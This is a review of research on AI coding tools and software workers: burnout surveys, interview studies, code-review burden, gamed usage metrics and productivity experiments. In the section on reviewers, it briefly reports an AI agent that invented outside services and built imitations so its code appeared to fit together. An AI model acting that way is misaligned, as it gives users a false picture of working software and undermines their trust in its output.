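Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, surveyed technology workers for Lenny's Newsletter, which covers product development and careers. The share who felt at least moderately burned out rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026, when more than a quarter were very or completely burned out. Respondents included product managers, designers and company founders, so the figures are not specific to engineers. The rise may partly reflect a change in who answered, and Segal and Rachitsky did not show that AI caused it.

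In one survey on how AI had changed people's view of themselves as professionals, 49% said they felt amplified, 19% felt destabilised or diminished, and 27% said their role was changing in a way that was neither clearly good nor bad. This is a less even split than the survey report suggests when it describes a workforce "splitting in two", half amplified by AI and half shaken by it. People who felt diminished were more burned out and less optimistic than those who felt amplified. Feeling diminished may have contributed to their burnout, or burnout may have made it harder for them to see AI as a help.

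About 12% of respondents belonged to a group whose members all said they resented pressure to use AI. They were the least optimistic about their careers and the least likely to think AI helped them. This fits the finding that people who feel forced to use AI are more anxious, but people who find the tools useless also have more reason to resent a mandate.

More respondents feared overwork than being replaced by AI. When asked what worried them about AI and their careers, 51% chose having to do more for the same pay, 46% an unsustainable pace, 41% a fall in the quality of their work, and 22% losing their job to AI. One wrote that the extra tasks made it "impossible to keep up with quality standards and not burn out". Although 41% were at least moderately worried about losing their job in the next year, this worry had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of their job AI was taking over.

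In the survey, people's ratings of their manager's effectiveness predicted burnout more strongly than any other factor, including company size, role and feelings about AI. This is consistent with the job demands-resources model, in which support at work is a resource. Burnout was lower at small companies, whereas Feng and colleagues found no clear difference by size. Founders, who were less burned out than employees and often run small firms, may explain part of that contrast.

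Some of the extra work appears to have accumulated in code review. Harness (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, commissioned a survey that April of 700 engineers and managers at large companies in five countries. Of the respondents, 81% said developers were spending more time on code review since adopting AI tools, and 28% put the increase at more than 30%. Some 46% said they had a problem with pressure to work faster than they could sustain.

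Engineers may be spending more time on review because they are taking more care or because they have more code to read. If a team produces 50% more code and spends 30% longer reviewing it, each line gets about 13% less review time. Harness did not publish the figures needed for this calculation on real teams. Its announcement attributes the 81% figure to respondents in general, while Harness's *AI Productivity Is Up. The Way We Measure It Is Falling Behind* attributes it to engineering leaders, who may not know exactly how developers spend their time.

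Harness also estimates that 31% of a developer's time goes on work that no metric records, including reviewing AI-generated code, fixing its bugs and switching between tools. Only 38% of organisations track time spent reviewing AI code. A manager who sees the extra code but not the extra checking will overestimate how much time AI has saved, and may set the next deadline too early. Harness has an interest in this result because it sells products for measuring and managing software delivery. But 89% of the engineering leaders in its survey said that AI had improved productivity, and 88% that it had improved developers' satisfaction, so respondents were not simply complaining about the tools.

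Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to protect people from burnout. The Linux Foundation's *Fast, Fragile, and Burned Out* (2026), an announcement of a Harness webinar, describes research in which more than half of 700 enterprise practitioners and leaders reported frequent or constant burnout. It also reports that 71% said releases or faults in live systems made developers work evenings or weekends at least once a week. The most burned-out teams were among the keenest users of AI. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found less burnout among people with a favourable view of AI, but they compared people with similar demands and resources, whereas the keenest teams in the Harness research may have had more work.

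### Technostress

Technostress is strain that comes from using technology and adapting to it. Researchers usually divide it into five types:

- overload, when technology makes people work more or faster
- invasion, when it brings work into their personal time
- complexity, when they feel they lack the skills to use it
- insecurity, when they fear that it will cost them their job
- uncertainty, when it keeps changing

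de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, looked for these types in written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. They recruited 102 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most of the rest through one South American software company. Zixuan Feng, who worked on the survey of 442 developers, is also a co-author, so the two studies do not come from entirely separate teams.

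When asked about difficult experiences with AI, 63 participants described software that was harder to understand, control or maintain. Fifty-nine described extra or more intense work, either because they had to check and correct AI output or because managers expected more. One said bosses were "giving me more work to do in less time". These counts don't measure how common the problems are, because participants were asked for examples of AI making work harder. Even so, 13 reported no such difficulty, and some of them said AI had made their jobs easier.

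The answers suggest that AI can overload engineers in two ways. Tools can produce plausible but faulty code that engineers have to check, and managers can shorten deadlines. Either can happen without the other. De Souza Santos and colleagues put both in the same category, so the count of 59 doesn't show how much of the overload came from employers. In answers to a separate question about careers, 25 participants mentioned new pressures from organisations, such as demands for faster delivery, more AI use or smaller teams.

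Participants also described losing control over code while they were, as one wrote, "still responsible for the consequences of that code." In the job demands-resources model, such an engineer has lost a resource, autonomy, while the demands of the job have stayed the same or grown. The study found overload, complexity, insecurity and uncertainty but no clear theme of work invading personal time, whereas the Harness research found evening and weekend work. De Souza Santos and colleagues plan to test the links between these stresses and exhaustion in a larger sample, using the same statistical method as Feng and colleagues.

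## Interviews and first-hand accounts

Surveys can link pressure at work to stress or skipped checks, but interviews show more of the steps in between. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began adopting AI.

### Pressure at a company without a mandate

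The company, which the researchers call SoftHouse, employs 1,200 people and builds software for fields such as public health and taxation, where a fault can have legal or safety consequences. In January 2025 it gave staff GitHub Copilot. It dropped the tool three months later, after engineers complained about the quality of the code, and moved to Anthropic's Claude tools. Staff didn't have to use them, but SoftHouse appointed an "AI ambassador" for each project and kept bringing up AI in company meetings. It also asked staff to rate their own AI use on a five-level scale, from novice to running agents, and hoped they would reach the upper levels.

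Some employees felt pressured by the scale. A lead engineer said managers were "pushing us towards a certain level". A test manager disliked having her AI use measured while the news was full of people losing their jobs to it, and was sure that "everybody is also motivated to use AI by fear". Managers tended to see the scale as a sign of progress. One described employees reaching levels 3 and 4, and a developer who had not written any code for a month.

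Alami and colleagues sorted what their 21 participants told them into five psychological costs. The table compares the ten software engineers with the other eleven, who were managers, architects and testers.

| Cost | What people described | Engineers (of 10) | Others (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Tools that change faster than anyone can learn them, and no clear idea of what counts as good use | 10 | 6 |
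| Accountability anxiety | Answering for code they cannot fully explain | 10 | 3 |
| Cognitive load intensification | Extra mental effort to check AI output | 7 | 1 |
| Craft identity disruption | Feeling less like a programmer when AI writes the code | 10 | 1 |
| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Less pride and enjoyment in the finished work | 10 | 2 |

One relevant passage in an interview was enough for an engineer to be counted, so a passing worry counted the same as a serious one. The interviewers also asked engineers directly how it felt to be responsible for code they had not written. A score of ten out of ten therefore means that every engineer recognised the problem when talking about their work, but it is weak evidence of how much the problem troubled them.

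Worrying about mistakes in AI output can also make engineers work harder. One senior engineer had to make a phone app receive notifications, which involved parts of Android and iOS he didn't understand. He no longer dreaded the task, because Claude would analyse it and propose a solution, but he then had to ask himself whether the solution worked and whether he could stand behind it. AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong", he said. A colleague with the same worry read the AI's output "line by line", because he was accountable for it, and found that he was working harder than before. He also felt he ought to do more because he now could.

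Pressure to use AI led at least some engineers at SoftHouse to check more, whereas the simplest version of the economic theory predicts that they would check less. This is probably largely because the company had long-standing audits and quality rules, and its engineers expected to answer for faults. In the two-task model, such a company rewards checking as well as output. Customers and competitors pressed SoftHouse to go faster, but no engineer quoted in the study described a manager halving a deadline.

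Fear of dismissal also made some people more careful. A test engineer refused to connect AI directly to other systems "because I won't get fired". The test manager also avoided advanced uses because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for someone in her role, saying "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". She had also said that fear drove people to use AI. Fear can have both effects if a worried employee uses AI often enough to be noticed but only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

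### How people coped

Participants regained control mainly by changing how they worked with the tools. They read the AI's plan before letting it start and its changes afterward. They also gave it simpler tasks, ran the existing tests before accepting anything, and sometimes slowed down on purpose. These are ordinary quality practices, but they take time that a tighter schedule might not allow.

Other people reduced the harm by limiting how they used AI. One engineer removed sensitive data before sending anything to a cloud service. Another began each day by programming without AI to keep his skills, and a junior engineer limited his use of it for the same reason. Some instead changed how they thought about the job. One participant said the work was "delivering software, not delivering code", a view that makes it easier to take pride in a product that AI partly wrote.

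The engineers simply put up with some of the drawbacks. When the interviewer asked one lead engineer how he dealt with the extra mental burden, he replied, "I don't. I just keep going." Others accepted that they no longer enjoyed programming at work, or looked for that enjoyment in their spare time.

Much of this coping depended on SoftHouse's engineers being free to write code by hand. The programmers in Shenzhen whose employer wants AI to generate 80% of their code have far less freedom to do so. Alami and colleagues say their study does not establish how people respond when an employer takes that freedom away. People under a strict mandate might have to put up with more of the drawbacks, but finding out would require interviewing them.

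Not everyone at SoftHouse felt worse off. A test engineer liked using AI because it found gaps in her tests. An architect was pleased to suddenly have a developer in his "back pocket" for building prototypes, although he also called himself "just a prompt monkey". A colleague suggested that the architects were enthusiastic because they no longer had a developer telling them no.

### Work that expanded without an order

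Employees can also put the pressure on themselves. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing work at a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye attended meetings, watched how people used AI, and conducted more than 40 interviews across different departments. The company did not require anyone to use AI, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*.

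In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye described three ways in which work grew more intense. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several things at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Ye and co-author Aruna Ranganathan wrote that people often did this without being asked.

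AI made work for engineers even when they were not the ones using it. Scientific American reports that they ended up helping colleagues who had vibe coded something and left it incomplete. For example, a marketing manager may feel very productive after building half a tool in an afternoon, but an engineer may then have to spend the next day finishing it.

Ye also described how voluntary effort can turn into delivery pressure as managers get used to the extra output and treat it as the normal standard. Suppose an engineer usually finishes one feature a week, then finishes two by sending prompts over lunch and after dinner. If the manager plans the next month around two features a week, the engineer loses the option of a normal lunch break, even if no one announced a new target. Ye warned that constant switching and too little rest could impair judgement and increase errors in the long run,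 but gave no measurements of errors.

The people Ye studied described sessions with AI more positively than their work as a whole. They felt momentum during a session, but some felt busier and less able to disconnect overall. This may help explain why Adaptavist's respondents said in June that vibe coding made work more enjoyable, while a larger group sounded gloomier in October about AI's effect on software development.

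Some of the strain seems to come from the tools themselves. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, describes Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience who chooses his own projects and hours and has no boss shortening his deadlines. Willison can run four agents on four different problems, but he is worn out by about 11 in the morning. An employed engineer who works the same way may be just as tired by then and may not be able to stop.

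Ye recommends that companies limit this rhythm, for example by pausing before major decisions, protecting blocks of time from interruption and handling less urgent AI output in batches. These habits would help people who overwork out of enthusiasm, but would do less for an engineer whose manager has already promised the second feature to a customer.

### Smaller teams and shorter deadlines

Amazon engineers gave the clearest account of employers demanding more work. The New York Times reported it in May 2025, and Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* summarises the article. The engineers said managers had raised expectations and shortened deadlines over the previous year. Some teams of about a dozen developers had shrunk by half but still had to deliver the same amount of code. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often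 had to be ready within a few days.

AI was technically optional for these engineers, but they said they needed it to meet output goals, which affected their performance reviews. A deadline can therefore push engineers to use AI as a usage mandate would, but they can't meet a deadline with pointless prompts. They have to produce something that at least appears to work.

According to Jacobs, Amazon said that collaboration and experimentation remained important and that AI was meant to augment engineers' expertise. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had argued that the company had to work faster or competitors would gain ground. He said Amazon's AI assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. But upgrading is repetitive work with a known end point, and designing a new feature may still take a team weeks.

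Jacobs also reports that nearly 80% of the AI's proposed changes shipped without further edits. The code may have been excellent, or reviewers may have approved whatever they saw. No one could tell which unless Amazon published how often those changes later failed.

Amazon engineers said they spent less time thinking through ideas with colleagues and more time checking what AI had written. Some compared the change to the arrival of robots in the company's warehouses, which had made jobs there more repetitive. Eliza Pan, a former employee who speaks for the campaign group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, said staff were worried about their careers and the quality of the work. The group opposes some of Amazon's plans for data centres, so it isn't neutral, but its members evidently wanted somewhere to discuss these worries.

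Multitudes, a New Zealand firm that sells tools for tracking engineering work, heard something similar in its own interviews. It found that developers were submitting more code outside their usual hours. Its chief executive, Lauren Peate, told Scientific American that people "were feeling additional pressure to get more work done", which seemed to contribute to the longer hours. The interviews are more informative about pressure than the hours alone, because someone may also work late out of interest or because of a child's school run.

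### What reviewers receive

When one engineer produces more code, other engineers have to read it. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) examined how developers talk about that burden. "AI slop" is low-quality material, mass-produced with AI, that looks competent at first glance. In September 2025 the researchers searched for the phrase on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and in three programming forums on Reddit. They analysed 1,154 posts. Claude Code first labelled the posts by theme, and the researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

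One team said it received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. At 45 minutes per pull request, that would take nearly four hours of every reviewer's day. Other reviewers felt they were doing the author's job. One described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another complained that authors were using reviewers to find out what was wrong with the AI's output, then passing the comments back to the AI as its next prompt.

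Some people submitted code they could not explain. One reviewer asked colleagues whether they knew what their code did and refused to approve it when they did not. A designer built an entire application with AI, and the freelancer hired to repair it deleted more than 90 of its 100 files. Reviewers also described faults that a quick reading could miss. One AI-written change skipped most of the user permission checks. An AI agent invented outside services and then built imitations of them, so the parts appeared to fit together.

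Several people blamed management for the volume. One, who supplied the paper's title, said there had been "a huge push for teams to adopt tools like Cursor". Another described executives running parts of the code through AI tools and pasting in the response as the answer to every technical problem. A third thought the sales pitch about speed was enough to create a subconscious incentive to rush work into production, even without instructions to do so.

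Developers had also found ways to defend their time:

- One group would not review a pull request of more than 500 lines.
- Some teams required authors to review their own changes before asking a colleague to.
- Others had authors explain the code in a live conversation, which quickly exposes someone who has not read it.
- Some organisations had a written rule that the author remains responsible for a pull request, whatever wrote it.

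A size limit is the easiest of these to enforce because a computer can count lines. But an author can split 2,000 lines into four pull requests, and the reviewers will have just as much to read. The live explanation is harder to evade, but it takes two people's time.

The search term made complaints almost certain, because people who are happy with AI-written code have little reason to call it slop. Baltes and colleagues also removed one thread because it dealt with using AI successfully. They labelled 256 posts as discussing the incentives behind slop, more than for any other theme. The count reflects what people who use the phrase like to argue about, and the researchers make no claim about developers in general.

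Google's research covers a wider range of opinion. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, report on 1,110 written answers from Google software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. The engineers were answering a question about how AI tools had affected their work over the previous three months, and its wording did not suggest that the effect was bad. In all ten kinds of task that the researchers distinguished, from writing code to learning, engineers mentioned faster work as well as false output and the burden of checking.

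Many of the benefits involved help with getting started. One engineer wrote, "I get frozen in front of a blank page", and valued having somewhere to put rough ideas. Others used AI to work in unfamiliar programming languages, or to summarise scattered documents that would have taken hours to read. Engineers who benefit in these ways might use AI heavily without being pressured to, and it might improve their work.

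These engineers were answering their own employer, but their complaints resemble those on Reddit. One felt somewhat more productive but said, "I spend more time babysitting the AI". Another wrote faster with AI, but the code was worse than what they could write alone. A third found reviewing colleagues' code much harder than writing it. Nobody chose these engineers for disliking AI, so their answers make it less likely that the burden of checking code is just a complaint from online forums.

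Google's engineers also said that AI prototypes can mislead managers. AI can produce a working prototype almost at once, but the remaining work, such as handling unusual cases and connecting the code to internal systems, can take longer than building the whole thing by hand. A manager who sees a discount-code feature working on Monday may promise it to customers for Wednesday. Baolin and Harvey advise companies not to reduce their time estimates until they have closed the gap between prototype and finished product. The pair don't report how many answers were favourable overall, and earlier survey questions may have prompted people to write about code generation.

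### Token use, code nobody understands, skimmed reviews and silence

Engineers under pressure to use AI tools describe responding in four ways that could harm software or waste money: they use tokens for show, ship code they do not understand, skim the code they review and keep quiet about their doubts. The evidence for these varies a good deal.

Using tokens for show is the best-documented practice. The Microsoft engineer who invented work for the AI told Orosz why and how, which is much stronger evidence than a rumour about colleagues. Microsoft's dashboards also tracked how much code engineers wrote by hand and how much AI wrote, so even a heavy token user could look old-fashioned for writing code by hand. At Meta, anyone could read colleagues' prompt records and see that some of the top-ranked people were producing throwaway work. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that some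 colleagues used MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, purely to raise their token counts, according to The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

Amazon said that reviews ignored these counts, but another employee told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it". Executives at both Amazon and Microsoft later told staff to stop using tokens for their own sake. Employers have little reason to admit to such waste, so this is good confirmation that it happened. A pointless task could also in principle harm a live system, because MeshClaw's agents can trigger the release of code, but none of the employees quoted described a case where this happened.

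There is also good evidence that engineers submit code they do not understand, but less evidence that pressure is the reason. The most direct account appears in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, in which a designer at a medium-sized technology company said staff had instructions to use agents for broad changes across the company's code. "There's no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure," the designer said, particularly with hundreds of programmers doing the same thing. By this account, following the instructions produced more code than people could read. But the account comes from one person, who is not a programmer, and the company can't give its side because the article doesn't name it.

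People also lose track of how their code works when no employer is pushing them. Srinivasa Desikan describes a team of students who found, less than two months into a project, that even small changes to their software broke other parts of it. Nobody on the team could explain the design. Their teacher, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between a system and its team's understanding of it. The students had a course deadline, but no usage target and no job to lose. At Google, an engineer working in an unfamiliar area compared using AI to "the blind leading the blind". Pressure probably makes the problem worse by leaving people less time to understand their code, but measuring how much worse would require comparing similar teams with different deadlines.

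There is surprisingly little first-hand evidence that reviewers skim pull requests. Many say that they have too much to read, but that does not show that they skim. On the team with 30 pull requests a day, spending ten minutes on each instead of 45 would save each reviewer about three hours, but nobody on the team reported doing this. The reviewers who refused long pull requests were doing the opposite of skimming. The clearest admission is from the engineer in Cal Newport's story, who found it easy to neglect reviewing, but he was talking about code that he had generated himself. Few people will tell an interviewer that they approve their colleagues' work without reading it, since they would be admitting to a failure that might harm customers. Interviews may be the wrong way to study skimming. Company records of how long each pull request was open and how many comments it received would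 give at least a rough guide.

Silence is hard to study for a similar reason. At SoftHouse, some people kept their AI experiments to themselves because they feared colleagues' judgement or weren't sure the rules allowed them. When the researchers showed participants the findings, one said that people had discussed some of them "in the corridors and during lunches" but had never confronted them openly. This is good evidence of silence within a company, but much of that silence was about how people used AI, and it was not mainly about engineers who saw unsafe deadlines.

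Employees at SoftHouse also voiced plenty of disagreement. One lead engineer said his teammates had raised concerns about quality and were "scared to be pushed to produce poor quality". The company had already abandoned Copilot after complaints. People may find it easier to criticise a tool than a manager's schedule, especially when the whole team dislikes the tool.

404 Media kept its interviewees anonymous because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared retribution from their employers, so they would probably be cautious about making the same remarks at work. At SoftHouse, the director of the AI programme recruited the participants, knew who they were, and took part herself. The researchers promised not to share the interviews with the company, but an engineer with serious doubts about the programme might still have declined to take part or softened the criticism. The interviews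 may therefore understate how often engineers there keep quiet about their doubts.

### From individual accounts to whole workforces

The notifications engineer's account shows how AI can make the same task both easier and more worrying. A count of hours saved would miss the worry. The accounts are more convincing where people in very different settings agree. Danish engineers in regulated fields, anonymous Reddit posters and Google employees all describe checking AI-written code, and they had no obvious reason to copy one another.

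Interviews and first-hand accounts cannot show how common these experiences are. The ten engineers at SoftHouse all felt anxious about accountability. If they had been a random sample, this would suggest that at least about 70% of the company's engineers felt some of that anxiety. But they volunteered, and people with something to say about AI were probably more likely to do so. Even a perfect sample would describe only one company, with unusually strict rules. Counting Reddit posts doesn't help either, because one angry developer can write many of them.

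Interviews also make it hard to separate causes. SoftHouse's engineers encountered new tools, a new measurement scale and alarming news about layoffs in the same year, and could only guess which of these was making them anxious. Alami and colleagues therefore present the links between pressure and distress as patterns in what people said, not as proven effects.

Junior engineers are largely missing from these accounts. Nineteen of the 21 people at SoftHouse had worked in software for at least ten years, so they had long-practised skills to lose and enough standing to insist on checking their work. Srinivasa Desikan, who studied more than four million posts and comments on Hacker News and Reddit, notes that Hacker News leans towards founders and senior engineers. He contrasts their accounts with that of a junior engineer in San Francisco, who felt he had become "basically a proxy to Claude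 Code" because he passed his manager's instructions on to the AI. This engineer worried that any new model might make his job unnecessary.

Accounts from offshore engineers, in cities such as Bangalore, are even harder to find. Their jobs grew out of foreign companies' demand for cheaper code, and AI now competes with them on price. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, offshoring comes up mainly as an insult, with one developer calling outsourced AI slop "the final boss". Offshore engineers may face a client's deadline, their employer's AI target and the possible loss of the contract all at once. They also have less freedom than a senior engineer in Denmark to spend the first part of the day writing code by hand.

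## Experiments on required and voluntary AI use

Unlike an interview study, an experiment can change one kind of pressure while holding the others constant. Most experiments on AI and programming have varied whether people were allowed to use the tools. Only one discussed here varied how much an employer required them to.

### A monthly quota of AI queries

Gong and colleagues studied a large medical-device company in China with about 9,000 workers. The company built a chat assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and opened it to all non-production staff on 1 March 2025. A salesperson using it could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of staff had tried it by the end of the month.

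On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all roughly 5,000 non-production employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month, about ten per working day. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

In April, 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. The company imposed the rule everywhere on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and some of these people might have tried the assistant anyway. But the share who had used it tripled in the month the rule began, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. About two in five employees had still not sent a query by the end of June. They may have thought the fine was unlikely, or preferred to risk it.

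Many engineers who used the assistant were clearly aiming for the quota. Among active users, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and only 5% sent more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month, rising to between 7% and 8% in the last few days before the deadline.

The company kept the text of every query, so Gong and colleagues could also check what people had asked. They sorted the queries with an AI model, whose labels closely matched those of three people who read a random sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries either exactly repeated one the same person had already made that month or had nothing to do with work. The queries unrelated to work included a request for a speech for a groom collecting his bride and a question about whether an air fryer would destroy the omega-3 in fish.

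The true share of wasted queries was probably higher than 31%. The count would have missed repeated questions with one word changed and sensible work questions whose answers the employee already knew. The Microsoft engineer who had AI look up things explained in the internal documentation would have been counted as a productive user. Still, most of the queries were about the employee's work, so the quota may also have given people some real practice.

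### Halving the quota

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation before acting. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

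This confusion created a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control produce groups they can compare. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Gong and colleagues took the change in branches that had switched and subtracted the change over the same months in branches that had not. For example, staff in one branch might go from 95 queries a month to 60 after the target falls, while staff in a branch with the old target go from 95 to 89. Six of the 35 lost queries would then probably have disappeared anyway, perhaps because of a holiday, and the lower target accounts for the other 29.

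The method works only if the branches would have followed the same trend had none of them switched. Local managers decided when to switch, possibly for reasons related to how their staff used AI. But the two sets of branches had similar employees, and their AI use showed no sign of diverging before the change. Employees at branches that switched had been sending more queries (88 a month per person, against 67 at the others), but that gap could be due to chance, and the method removes any constant difference between branches.

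| Monthly result per employee | Change caused by the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about 1% to 15% |

Total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The 90% figure is uncertain because the interval for the change in useful queries includes a loss of 14 a month. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend over time, useful queries fell by 8.7, and repeated or off-task queries still accounted for 73% of the decline.

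Useful queries changed little on average because two groups responded in opposite ways. Employees who had come close to the old target in at least one month sent about 39 fewer wasteful queries after the cut, but also about 20 fewer useful ones, so the higher target had been prompting some useful work with the assistant. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer wasteful queries and 14 more useful ones. Perhaps a target of 100 seemed achievable to people who had given up on 200. More employees than usual also tried the assistant for the first time around when their branch switched to the lower target, which fits this explanation.

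The sales result covers more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, and saved time alone can't easily explain it. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. If each query took five minutes, they saved two and a half hours, or about 1.6% of a 160-hour month, yet their sales rose by 7%. The old quota may have done extra harm by causing a rush at the end of the month, when some salespeople may have been trying to close deals. The true gain may also have been near the bottom of the interval. Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

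The study strongly supports the prediction that usage mandates raise recorded use more than useful work. No branch abolished its target, so the study does not show that companies should have no quota. Gong and colleagues warn that a target can also be too low to get people past the effort of learning.

The results are harder to apply to software. The quota covered sales, research, technical support and administrative staff, and software engineers were probably a small minority, though one sample request was for a C program to control a buzzer. Employees were also using a chat assistant, and asking it a pointless question puts no fault into a product, so the quota was more like Salesforce's minimum spending than the Shenzhen target for AI-written code. In the two-task model, the queries competed with selling for the employee's time, and they could compete with code review in the same way.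 But nobody measured code quality, and the company did not use the policy to shorten deadlines or threaten jobs.

### Coding speed with and without AI

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck at the start. Trials of AI coding tools usually allow AI for some work and forbid it for the rest. They can show whether the time savings that managers build into deadlines are real, but not what effect a mandate has.

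The best-known trial is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

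When the coin toss allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used the Cursor editor with versions of Claude that are now long out of date. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

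The 19% slowdown is not a guide to what today's coding agents can do, but the mistaken belief that AI saved time is still relevant, because managers often set deadlines by asking engineers how long something will take. Suppose a project would take 100 hours by hand. Developers who believe that AI saves 20% will promise it in 80 hours, but if AI really adds 19%, they will need 119. They will have set themselves a severe deadline without any pressure from managers. This can happen with better tools too. If an agent cuts the work to 70 hours but everyone expects 50, the team is still 20 hours short and can easily make up the time by checking less.

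The trial put little pressure on the developers. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. The projects also had strict standards for new code, and the recorded times included time spent on changes reviewers asked for. An employer with looser standards might have seen AI save time in the same period, because its engineers would have stopped work sooner.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Many developers did not want to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new results unreliable, mainly for this reason. They had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

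The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest.

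The main reason is that the experiment missed the developers who expected the most from AI, since they were the least willing to work without it. Those who took part also held back tasks on which AI would probably have helped a lot. Between 30% and 50% of them said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for two of them and make no difference to the other two. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the two tasks that AI can't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

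Some developers also did not finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others reported that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A trial that compares only hours would count an hour saved by writing no tests the same as an hour saved on typing, although they are not the same kind of productivity gain.

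No employer required these volunteers to use AI for this work, yet some would rather turn down paid tasks than do them without it. One said that going back to the old way felt like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Developers like these do not need a usage mandate. But they may not be typical, because people who contribute to open-source projects in their own way and time can choose the tools that suit them.

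METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6. This pilot study measured the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all. Researchers could use a similar design to study pressure by varying the deadline and keeping the model the same.

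### Changing code that someone else wrote with AI

Faster work may leave problems for whoever has to change the code later. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small web application, about half of them written with AI. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to understand, those who received it should have taken longer to change it or done a worse job.

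Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long developers took to extend inherited code or in the quality of the extended code. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written by hand. There were few participants and their times varied widely, so the confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The researchers scored quality with software that looks for features known to make code hard to read. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells this software, but the completion times do not depend on it.

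The lack of a significant difference makes it unlikely that AI assistance had made this code drastically harder to maintain, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Only 75 finished, which reduced that chance to 57% and left a 17% chance of detecting a small effect.

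The conditions also favored quality. Participants were volunteers working at home with no deadline, and one spent about 13 hours on the task to do it as a consultant would for a client. Several others wondered in their comments how much to test or tidy the code. Developers under delivery pressure are less likely to have time for such questions. The experiment therefore supports the view that careful developers can use AI without producing messy code, but it doesn't rule out the theory that rushed developers will produce it.

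Borg and colleagues kept only solutions that passed a set of automatic tests. This could have hidden a problem if AI users had failed the tests much more often, but similar numbers in both groups never submitted a working solution (20 of those assigned to use AI and 23 of the others). Large submissions were not always low in quality. One participant used the AI as much as possible and submitted 10,788 new lines, mostly comments, tests and a large ready-made library. The code had the second-highest quality score in the first phase, though a reviewer would still have had to deal with all those lines.

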